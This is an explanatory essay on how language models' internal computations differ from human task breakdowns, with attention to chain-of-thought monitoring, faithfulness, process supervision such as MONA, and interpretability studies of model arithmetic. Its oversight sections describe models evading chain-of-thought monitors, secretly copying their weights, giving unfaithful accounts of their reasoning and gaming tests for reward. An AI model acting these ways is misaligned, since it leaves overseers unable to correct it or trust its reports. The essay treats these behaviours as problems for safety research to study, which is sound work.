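# Human task breakdowns and the computations AI models actually use

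## What it means for a model to solve a task by other steps than ours

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, are programs that continue text. An automatic training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it predicts text better. Any methods the model has for adding numbers or planning a sentence come from this training rather than from steps someone wrote down. People usually teach and check a task by dividing it into steps, each with its own intermediate result, which is called a task decomposition. Many of the people who train and supervise AI systems assume, often without saying so, that a model's computation divides into about the same steps. When it doesn't, there is a mismatch between the steps people assume and the computation that produces the model's answer.

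### Column addition as a graph

School pupils add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

The procedure can also be drawn as a graph, with a point for each number and an arrow from each number to whatever depends on it. The four digits are at the bottom. Arrows run from the 6 and the 9 up to the units sum, 15, and from the 15 to the last digit of the answer, 5, and the carry, 1. Arrows also run from the 3 and the 5 to their sum, 8. The 8 and the carry lead to the answer's tens digit, 9, and the answer's two digits lead to 95. The numbers between the original digits and the answer (15, 5, 1, 8 and 9) are intermediate values.

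The longest path in this graph has four arrows, from the 6 to 15, to the carry, to 9, to 95. Extra helpers cannot shorten it because each value on the path depends on the one before. Complexity theorists call this length the depth of the graph. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the depth of a neural network as the length of the longest path through the shallowest graph that computes the same function. They limit the graph's size because a big enough lookup table would otherwise make any function look shallow.

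### How a language model produces an answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms each token's list separately. The model picks the next token from the output of the last layer. A forward pass is one run through the layers, which produces one token. If the model has a single token for 95 and answers immediately, it has to compute the whole sum in one forward pass.

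A single forward pass has a fixed number of serial steps. A model with forty layers runs all forty whether the input is 3 + 4 or a question about a long contract. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as making the computation wider but never deeper.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rule of thumb for the number of steps in an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It multiplies the number of layers by the sum of three terms: four times the base-2 logarithm of the length of each token's list, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens in the text, and 17. For forty layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, that comes to 40 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 3,280 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only forty more. (By contrast, He and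 colleagues count a sum of any length as one step, so the length of the text adds nothing to their count.) For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds between 4,490 and 11,662. Each step in these figures is a single addition or multiplication, so one step in a pupil's sense, such as carrying the 1, may take many of them.

Writing tokens lets a model carry out more steps in sequence. Each token the model produces is fed back in at the bottom layer, so a result from the top of the network becomes available to the lowest layers on the next pass. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can start the next pass with the carry already in hand. The text a model writes like this before its answer is its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem.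 In theory, the gain is large. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that T logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of rounds of parallel work.

That argument concerns how many steps the chain supplies. It does not require the words to describe the steps truthfully or to be readable by a person, as He and colleagues point out about their own theorems.

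Some newer models are looped, meaning that they send the same token through the same layers more than once before they write anything. In some of them the number of loops is fixed. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves like a network 44 layers deep. In other designs the model sets the number of loops for each token, and only the maximum is fixed. Looping drew public attention in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in its Astra model. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. In a statement quoted by Raschka, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of the company's frontier models was within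 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The mildest difference is in the order of the steps. Someone who adds from the left gets 8 first, then 15, the carry and 9. They still compute every value in the pupil's graph, and each arrow still links a value to one computed from it, so a teacher who checks the values one by one will find them all.

Doing in parallel what we do serially is a larger departure from our steps. It makes little difference with two-digit numbers, because a machine that finds the column sums 15 and 8 at the same time must still wait for the carry. With twenty-digit numbers, a pupil may have to pass a carry through twenty columns, one after another. A machine can instead look at all the columns at once and note which ones produce a carry by themselves (their digits sum to 10 or more) and which would only pass one on (their digits sum to 9). It then merges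 these notes in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until it has worked out every carry. Doubling the number of digits adds about one round of merging. The carries are correct, but there is no point at which the machine has finished the tens and not yet begun the hundreds. It also notes which columns would pass on a carry, which pupils never write down, so this kind of mismatch tends to lead to the next one.

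A computation can use different intermediate values from ours. To add 36 and 59, one can round 59 up to 60, add 36 to get 96, and subtract 1 to get 95, without the 15 or the carry that the school method produces. A memorised table of sums gives the answer with no intermediate values at all. All three methods give 95 when done correctly, but they can lead to different errors. A pupil who forgets the carry answers 85, while someone who rounds up and forgets to subtract the 1 answers 96. An examiner who knows only the school method would expect the first error but be puzzled by the second.

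A model may also compute the expected values but represent them in an unfamiliar way. Many pocket calculators work in decimal but store each digit as four binary signals, so that 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. Such a calculator computes the same carry as the pupil, but in a notation the pupil could not read. David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, observed that every representation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to recover. It is easy to see from the numeral 37 that the number is not a power of ten, and from its binary form, 100101, that it is not a power of two. Any intermediate values a language model computes are hard to read at first, because each is a pattern across thousands of numbers. A researcher who finds no carry may be studying a model that does not carry, or may have looked for the wrong pattern.

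The remaining kind is a mismatch between the computation and the report of it. A pupil may carry the 1 like everyone else but tell the teacher the story about 60, which describes different steps. The reverse also occurs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it got 95, describes carrying the 1, although it had worked along parallel paths. In either case, anyone who knows the steps only from the report will get them wrong.

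### When two procedures count as the same

All of this assumes that we can tell whether two procedures are the same, but the answer depends on the level of description. Marr distinguished three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is what the cash register computes and why. It adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, neither does splitting them into two piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr noted that these conditions define addition. The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying from the right. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr wrote that a child who adds from right to left and a cash register may use the same algorithm, though one runs on neurons and the other on wires and transistors.

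At the top level, the pupil, the person who rounds to 60 and the memorised table all do the same thing, while at the bottom level hardly any two devices do. Arguments about mismatch are nearly always about the middle level, which can be described in more or less detail. For example, a general-purpose computer adds in binary. It holds 36 as 100100 and 59 as 111011, adds the columns from the right, and carries whenever a column comes to more than 1. Only the leftmost column does, and the result is 1011111, which is 95. The pupil's method can be correctly described as "add the columns from the right and carry" or, more specifically, as "add the units and carry the ten". The computer's method fits the first description but not the second, because the computer never forms 15 and its single carry comes from the thirty-twos column, which the pupil's sum does not have.

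So the claim that a model "does column addition" means little until someone specifies the graph, including which intermediate values it contains and how fine the steps between them are. Researchers can formally test whether a network's internal states match a given graph, but a person has to supply the graph. Even finding an intermediate value such as 15 inside a model would not show the finer steps that produced it, or whether the model had worked it out or remembered it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a related point about their own measure, that a single point in a graph is a snapshot of part of the computation, not the algorithm itself.

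Language models complicate the other levels too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to them and puts the training objective, predicting the next token, at the top. A person who types a sum thinks the problem is addition, but the model was trained to predict text, and correct sums are a small part of that. So it is debatable what the model computes, let alone how. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that, at the middle level, Marr's scheme is trivial for a trained network until someone interprets its internal states. Before that, we can say only that the representation is lists of numbers and the algorithm is the forward pass, which is true of every model and every task.

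### What training and oversight assume about steps

Oversight means checking what an AI system does, directly or with other software, and correcting it where necessary. One way to do this is to read the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends further work on reading these chains for signs of an intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will be missed. This method assumes that the model writes down the steps that matter. The fixed depth of a forward pass gives some reason to believe this for tasks that need long serial work, but not for tasks that fit inside one pass.

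A chain of thought doesn't have to match the model's computation completely to be useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability only by how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain could be monitorable in this sense and still misdescribe half of the arithmetic.

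Outcome supervision trains a model with feedback on its final answer only, so it assumes nothing about the steps. An answer of 95 earns the reward even if it was a lucky guess. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's practice as optimising the outcomes of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself, so that training creates no direct incentive to hide anything in the chain of thought. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, which assumes that the grader can recognise a good step. If its purpose is to shape how the model works and not only what it writes, it also assumes that the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. A grader using the school method as the answer key would mark down "36 + 60 = 96, less 1", although every step is valid, and would give full marks to a written carry that played no part in reaching 95.

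Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) defines it in much the same way. The notion assumes that, at some level of description, the computation has parts that sentences can correspond to. For example, "I carried the 1" is true of the pupil and also of the pocket calculator, though the calculator uses another notation. It is false of the person who rounded to 60. Whether it is true of the computer that adds in binary depends on which carry the speaker means.

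## Four views on whether the difference matters

Claude works out 36 + 59 along parallel paths and then describes carrying the 1. People who work on AI oversight draw different lessons from a case like this. On the sceptical view, nobody should audit a model by reading its account of itself. On the internals view, overseers should trace the parallel paths, since those produced the answer. Holders of the bottleneck view reply that a two-digit sum is too easy to prove much: a model can do it without writing anything, whereas it could not carry out a long and dangerous plan that way. On the step-checking view, it is enough to check that 36 and 59 make 95. (The names are shorthand, and some people hold more than one of these views.)

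### The sceptical view: written steps are not the computation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set three conditions that an explanation must meet before anyone can rely on it. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic, statistics or law. They must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. They must also be complete, disclosing the relevant factors that influenced the answer, though not every internal operation. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it meets all three conditions, so they use the word for the quality of the reasoning as well as for its accuracy as a report.

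One of their examples is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which has a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, so the written derivation omits what determined the answer.

The main premise is that a transformer processes information in many components at once, while text is a single line of sentences. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division. A sentence about any one of these paths leaves out the others. The paths can also be redundant, so if a researcher blocks one, another takes over, and deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without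 further checks, such as causal tests on the model's internal states. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

The argument from parallel computation shows that the text is incomplete, not that it is irrelevant, and Barez and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They would keep chains of thought for communication, and they allow that the written steps may be part of the computation on complex tasks. Researchers would have to establish this task by task.

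Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further. They accept that models solve more problems if training teaches them to write before they answer, but deny that the writing has to mean anything to a reader. They suggest, as a speculation, that it works like an addition to the prompt. Let T be the task and A some extra text. Training only has to find an A such that

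P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This inequality can hold even if A is invalid as a derivation or unreadable. People trying to get round models' safety rules have found strings of gibberish that change what models do. The text models write before an answer resembles human working, including phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute", but Kambhampati and colleagues think this resemblance may be an accident of training on human writing.

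If they are right, making the text look more human only encourages misplaced trust. They recommend that anyone who needs to trust a solution verify it, and that developers optimise the intermediate text for accuracy alone, even if it stops looking like language. They make an exception for tool calls, the commands a model sends to other programs, because those programs must be able to interpret them.

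### The internals view: the computation is unfamiliar but people can read it

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, agree that a model's own explanation of how it works is unreliable. Anthropic points out that people can't explain how their own brains work either. Its researchers assume that models develop their own strategies during training, and that the computations behind every word contain these strategies.

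Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, points out in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can see every weight and internal state of their own models. They can also rerun the same input as often as they like and change any part of the network to see what happens. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things with far worse access. Goodfire also argues that networks tend to settle on structure that people can describe, even if no one would have designed it, and cites work on how models represent and add numbers as one example. On this view, overseers should learn to read the internals and eventually to repair them.

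On this view, a mismatch is a discovery and not necessarily a danger. Goodfire favours methods that let the model's own structure emerge over ones that impose the researcher's preconceptions. Once researchers have a candidate graph of the computation, they can test it using causal abstraction. Roughly, a network carries out the graph if changing one of the network's internal states has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching value in the graph. For example, if a model carries the 1 when adding 36 + 59, overwriting the state that represents the carry with "no carry" should change its answer from 95 to 85.

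However, full access to a model does not guarantee a short description of it. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method showed might be an artefact of the tools. A person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a modern chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Goodfire grants that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people could ever explain. It is optimistic partly because people have put so little effort into the problem so far. Eric Ho, who wrote the essay, guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time.

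### The bottleneck view: hard tasks force reasoning into the text

The best-known statement of this view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and others. They argue that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning, which needs working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. For a long enough series of steps, a transformer has no working memory except the text it writes. Because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use words much as people do. So if a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought, by default in a form people can understand, and a monitor can look for it there.

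The premise about memory follows from a limit on attention. When the model processes a later token, attention lets it use results from earlier tokens, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. In a forty-layer model, a result from layer 30 can therefore feed at most ten more layers of work, however many tokens follow. To use the result in layer 1, the model has to write it in its output.

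Kambhampati and colleagues use a closely related fact for the opposite purpose. They dismiss a model's "aha" because the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having that one extra token as input. On the bottleneck view, the tokens matter for this same reason. The two sides actually disagree about whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean.

The link between planning and serial work has some support from theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can plan in these processes. The result concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular harmful plan would fit inside a particular model's forward pass.

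The premise about readability is harder to define. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is whether training optimised the text to imitate human writing or to please human readers, with few competing incentives. Redwood Research builds on the second test with a rule that developers can apply before training starts. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, and if the developers have not added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, does not change whether tokens count as readable under this rule, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. A model that has to write its reasoning down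 might therefore still write something that nobody can follow.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also qualifies its own conclusion. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. The paper distinguishes between a model's need to think out loud (necessity) and its tendency to do so (propensity). Models often write out thoughts they could have kept inside a forward pass, and monitors catch some misbehaviour that way. But a model may not need to write out its reasoning on an easy task, so a clean chain of thought there is weak evidence of safety.

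Monitoring a model's chain of thought may fail even when the model needs that text to reach its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a model that diagnoses a patient. The model may have to write in order to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but the patient's age can then tip the diagnosis within a single forward pass, without the text ever mentioning age. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases. The text may be necessary only for reaching the answer, it may also be necessary for processing the factor that the monitor is looking for, or the model may have to devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to that factor. They report monitoring failures in the first two cases and expect monitoring to become reliable only in the third. This suggests that the bottleneck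 view works better for a long plan to steal weights than for a bias or a simple decision to give a wrong answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning "fragile". More reinforcement learning on outcomes could pull the written reasoning away from ordinary language, because the reward doesn't depend on legibility. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it less faithful. Rewarding only answers that look good may have a similar effect, since the same weights produce both. New architectures could also remove the need to write reasoning down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in a standard transformer, a longer text adds very little to the longest possible chain of unwritten reasoning. In a recurrent network, which passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, every extra token can add to that chain. The chain's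 length has no limit if a model can store unreadable notes and come back to them later.

OpenAI's Astra shows that the concern is practical. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, but said that it still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. They roughly match the bottleneck view, which predicts that monitoring will keep working longest on hard tasks.

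### The step-checking view: a step can be sound however the model found it

*The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, proposes trusting AI systems on the same basis as engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody had seen a telescope like it unfold in space, but the engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules.

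Ought wants developers to divide long tasks into short steps that make sense by themselves, and to judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for instance, a system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't and summarise the rest. Ought prefers this to training on results, which come too late for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead. Where developers can measure results, a capable system may learn to raise its score without doing the task well.

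Ought breaks tasks into steps as a person would, but this breakdown sits outside the network. Ought accepts that a neural network doing one of the steps will use whatever computation happens to work, and requires only that the step be small and have a job people can check. Giving the parts of a network sensible names doesn't guarantee that they work as a person would expect. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go and chess, has a "dynamics network" that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusted all of MuZero's parts together to maximise reward, so the dynamics network need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

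Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training rule, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. (*Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives MONA as another name for process-based supervision. It adds that Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought's essay when he wrote about the idea, said he got it mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.) Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

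r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA keeps r₁ and replaces everything after it with the overseer's approval. This approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the results.

Suppose that a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives thorough tests a score of 0.8 and very easy ones 0.7. The program later earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it favours the easy tests (1.7) over the thorough ones (1.4). MONA counts only the overseer's score when it rewards the test-writing step, so it favours the thorough tests (0.8) over the easy ones (0.7). This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that easy tests will raise the program's score, as long as it doesn't rate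 them above thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol was outside it, because top players at first thought the move was a mistake. Much oversight research aims to widen the spotlight. MONA is meant to keep the model inside it by rewarding a step only as far as the overseer can see the point of it. The model can arrive at the step through any internal computation, but the overseer's approval must not depend on the step's outcome, or the model will again have an incentive to set up later rewards.

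A model trained with MONA would probably never find Move 37, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems. MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that take only one step, so the steps must be small enough to judge. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it may keep pursuing a long-term goal if it has picked one up in some other way.

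This view depends most on whether people can check a step without knowing where it came from. They can check a sum this way, but a diagnosis is harder because it may rest on a bias and still come with a textbook justification. Barez and colleagues consider the argument that a plausible explanation is useful even if the model reached its answer differently. They object that in high-stakes work, such an explanation can lead people to trust the model too much and can hide systematic errors.

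### Which views can stand together

Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Rohin Shah and David Lindner co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and *MONA*. Their positions are consistent because a chain of thought can leave out much of the computation and still have to contain some of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also describes written reasoning as an incomplete representation.

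Kambhampati and colleagues' advice conflicts with the bottleneck view. They would let developers replace the words with arbitrary lists of numbers if that made answers more accurate, a change that would help make it possible for models to do long reasoning without writing it down. They also take the pleas to protect a "fragile" connection as a sign that even its defenders know how weak it is. They prefer to verify solutions, which brings them close to the step-checkers.

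The internals view is compatible with most of the others, and the disagreement is mostly about timing. Barez and colleagues want causal tests inside the network but doubt that current tools scale well to larger models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* predicts that reliable tools will require further breakthroughs, while monitors can already read text. Ought calls interpretability complementary to its own work and says that better decomposition would reduce how much depends on interpretability.

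The bottleneck and step-checking views conflict more, though how much depends on what counts as a step. If the overseer approves lines of the chain of thought, the model may learn to write lines that win approval, regardless of what it computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists this among the dangers, but it also says that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. If the overseer approves actions, such as a set of tests, the chain of thought is under less direct pressure. The internals view could have the same problem. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to steer training, and a model might then learn internals that only appear right when examined with those tools.

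The views make different predictions on six questions.

| Disputed question | Views it separates |
|---|---|
| Do models compute steps that people can describe? | Internals view (yes, if unfamiliar ones) and sceptical view (the work is too spread out for a step-by-step account) |
| Can anyone tell which steps a model computed? | Internals view (yes, by changing its internal states) and bottleneck view (not yet reliably) |
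| Does written reasoning produce the answer? | Bottleneck view (on hard tasks, at least in part) and sceptical view (often not) |
| How much can models do without writing? | Bottleneck view (too little for most dangerous plans) and sceptical view (enough to make the text misleading) |
| What does rewarding each step change? | Step-checking view (what the model does) and bottleneck view (perhaps only what it writes) |
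| Can an overseer check a step without knowing how the model found it? | Step-checking view (yes, if the step is small enough) and internals view (not if the problem is a hidden motive) |

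## How language models add numbers

Some people think a language model's computation has steps that humans can describe, and others doubt it. Addition is a good test because most people know the school method, and researchers can run a model on thousands of sums that differ only in their numbers.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified version of part of the network from features, internal signals that each respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They labeled the features by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each one.

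One path in the trace works with rough magnitudes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The full trace also has a path of intermediate precision. When the paths combine, 95 gets the most support because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

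The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing features and checking how the answer changed. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same because the rough path still worked, while the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough features weakened the estimate near 92 but didn't affect the last-digit path. But the explanation doesn't predict every result. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given a last digit of 2.

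Claude has a feature for the pair "6 and 9" because a single feature can't detect "ends in 5" from the two numbers in one step. A feature adds up its inputs from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let f(a) be the input from the first number and g(b) the input from the second. Suppose the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive. Then the sum of all four terms is positive, so at least one of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. A network needs an intermediate step to get from two numbers to a property of their sum, and Claude uses a memorised addition table for single digits.

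Claude's last-digit path computes the final 5 but, as far as the trace shows, never produces a carry. A carry isn't needed because the rough estimate already includes what the ones digits add to the sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They also traced how it produced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's account is right that the 6 and the 9 determine the last digit, but the carry and the order of the steps come from the method taught in school. The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

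The feature for "6 and 9" is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year, 1995. The journal began around 1960, so its volume numbers ending in 6 go with years ending in 5. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that Claude reuses the addition table wherever a text requires addition.

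### A bag of heuristics

Other researchers had already found something similar in open models, whose weights anyone can download. The phrase "bag of heuristics" comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). A heuristic here is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and raises the score of plausible answers.

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. They located the parts that matter by patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input, such as 21 + 17, to see what changes. This gave them a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. They then measured the score each model gave the correct answer, on a scale where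 the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part fixed at its average value scores 0. With only the circuit working normally, a model scored 0.96.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about the middle layer on, neurons at that position raise the scores of likely answers. Each neuron computes a single number from the token's list, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the list. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to produce correct answers.

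One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. By itself it can't distinguish 158 from 171. If other neurons separately raised the scores of even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and numbers between 140 and 165, each neuron would slightly boost many wrong answers, but only 158 would get a boost from all of them.

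Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to sort the neurons into types. It compared the sums that activated a neuron most with the sums that fit a given rule, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each arithmetic operation. The types include ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of identical numbers. The researchers chose these types themselves after looking at plots, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model this way.

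To test whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest, they ran two experiments with ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed. In one, they switched off every neuron of a given type, then tested 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on the others. The model still got many of the problems to which the rule applied right, partly because the remaining rules still favoured the correct answer.

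In the other experiment, Nikankin and colleagues listed the rules that should apply to each problem, given its numbers and answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This is stronger evidence for the account because it shows that the labels can be used to predict which neurons a particular problem depends on.

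The account explains wrong answers less well. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, they found that more rules, on average, covered the ones it got wrong, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. The rules gave the correct number a smaller total boost in those cases. For instance, a neuron for even numbers might not activate for 226, or might boost 158 too weakly. But the difference in total boost was slight, so it can only partly explain the errors.

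They also checked whether the heuristics had replaced a tidier method during training. Pythia's developers had published copies of the model from many stages of training. In every copy that could do arithmetic well, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the heuristics appear to have been the main method from the start.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model's bag of rules for arithmetic depends on how a problem is worded. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as bare symbols, Python code and short stories, and found that the most important neurons overlapped across all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over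 97% of failed additions and subtractions, which shows that the later layers can use the same signals whether the problem came from a story or a line of code. It doesn't show where the failed run went wrong, because the copied activity may already contain the right answer.

### Number circles and the Clock method

Many of the heuristics concern remainders, such as whether a number is even or what its last digit is. A position on a circle is a convenient way to store a remainder, as a clock face shows the hour but not how many times the hand has gone round. A number circle with period T puts the number n at an angle of 360° × n/T. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 6, 16 and 36 are all at 216°. Researchers also call this representation a Fourier feature.

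*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a component that grows roughly linearly with the number. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. This scheme describes a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on each of the four circles.

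They propose that models add with the "Clock" method, which earlier researchers had found in tiny networks trained on remainder arithmetic. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. Since it holds cosines and sines instead of the angles themselves, it would need something like the angle-addition formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 36 + 59, the method gives the following results. The sine comes to 0 in all three rows.

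| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Cosine of the combined angle | Combined angle | Answer must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 1 × (−1) − 0 × 0 = −1 | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0.31 × 0.31 − 0.95 × (−0.95) ≈ 1 | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | (−0.81) × 0.81 − (−0.59) × (−0.59) ≈ −1 | 180° | a number ending in 5 |

These circles can't distinguish 95 from 85. The model needs the circle of period 100 to tell them apart. On that circle, 36 is at 129.6°, 59 is at 212.4° and their sum is at 342°, the position of 95. This circle would be enough by itself if the model computed it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The circle of period 2 helps prevent this error because it puts 94 and 95 on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the use of several circles with people's use of decimal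 digits instead of a slide rule, which loses precision because it represents numbers as lengths. Decimal digits also work like a number circle because the last digit returns to 0 after every ten numbers.

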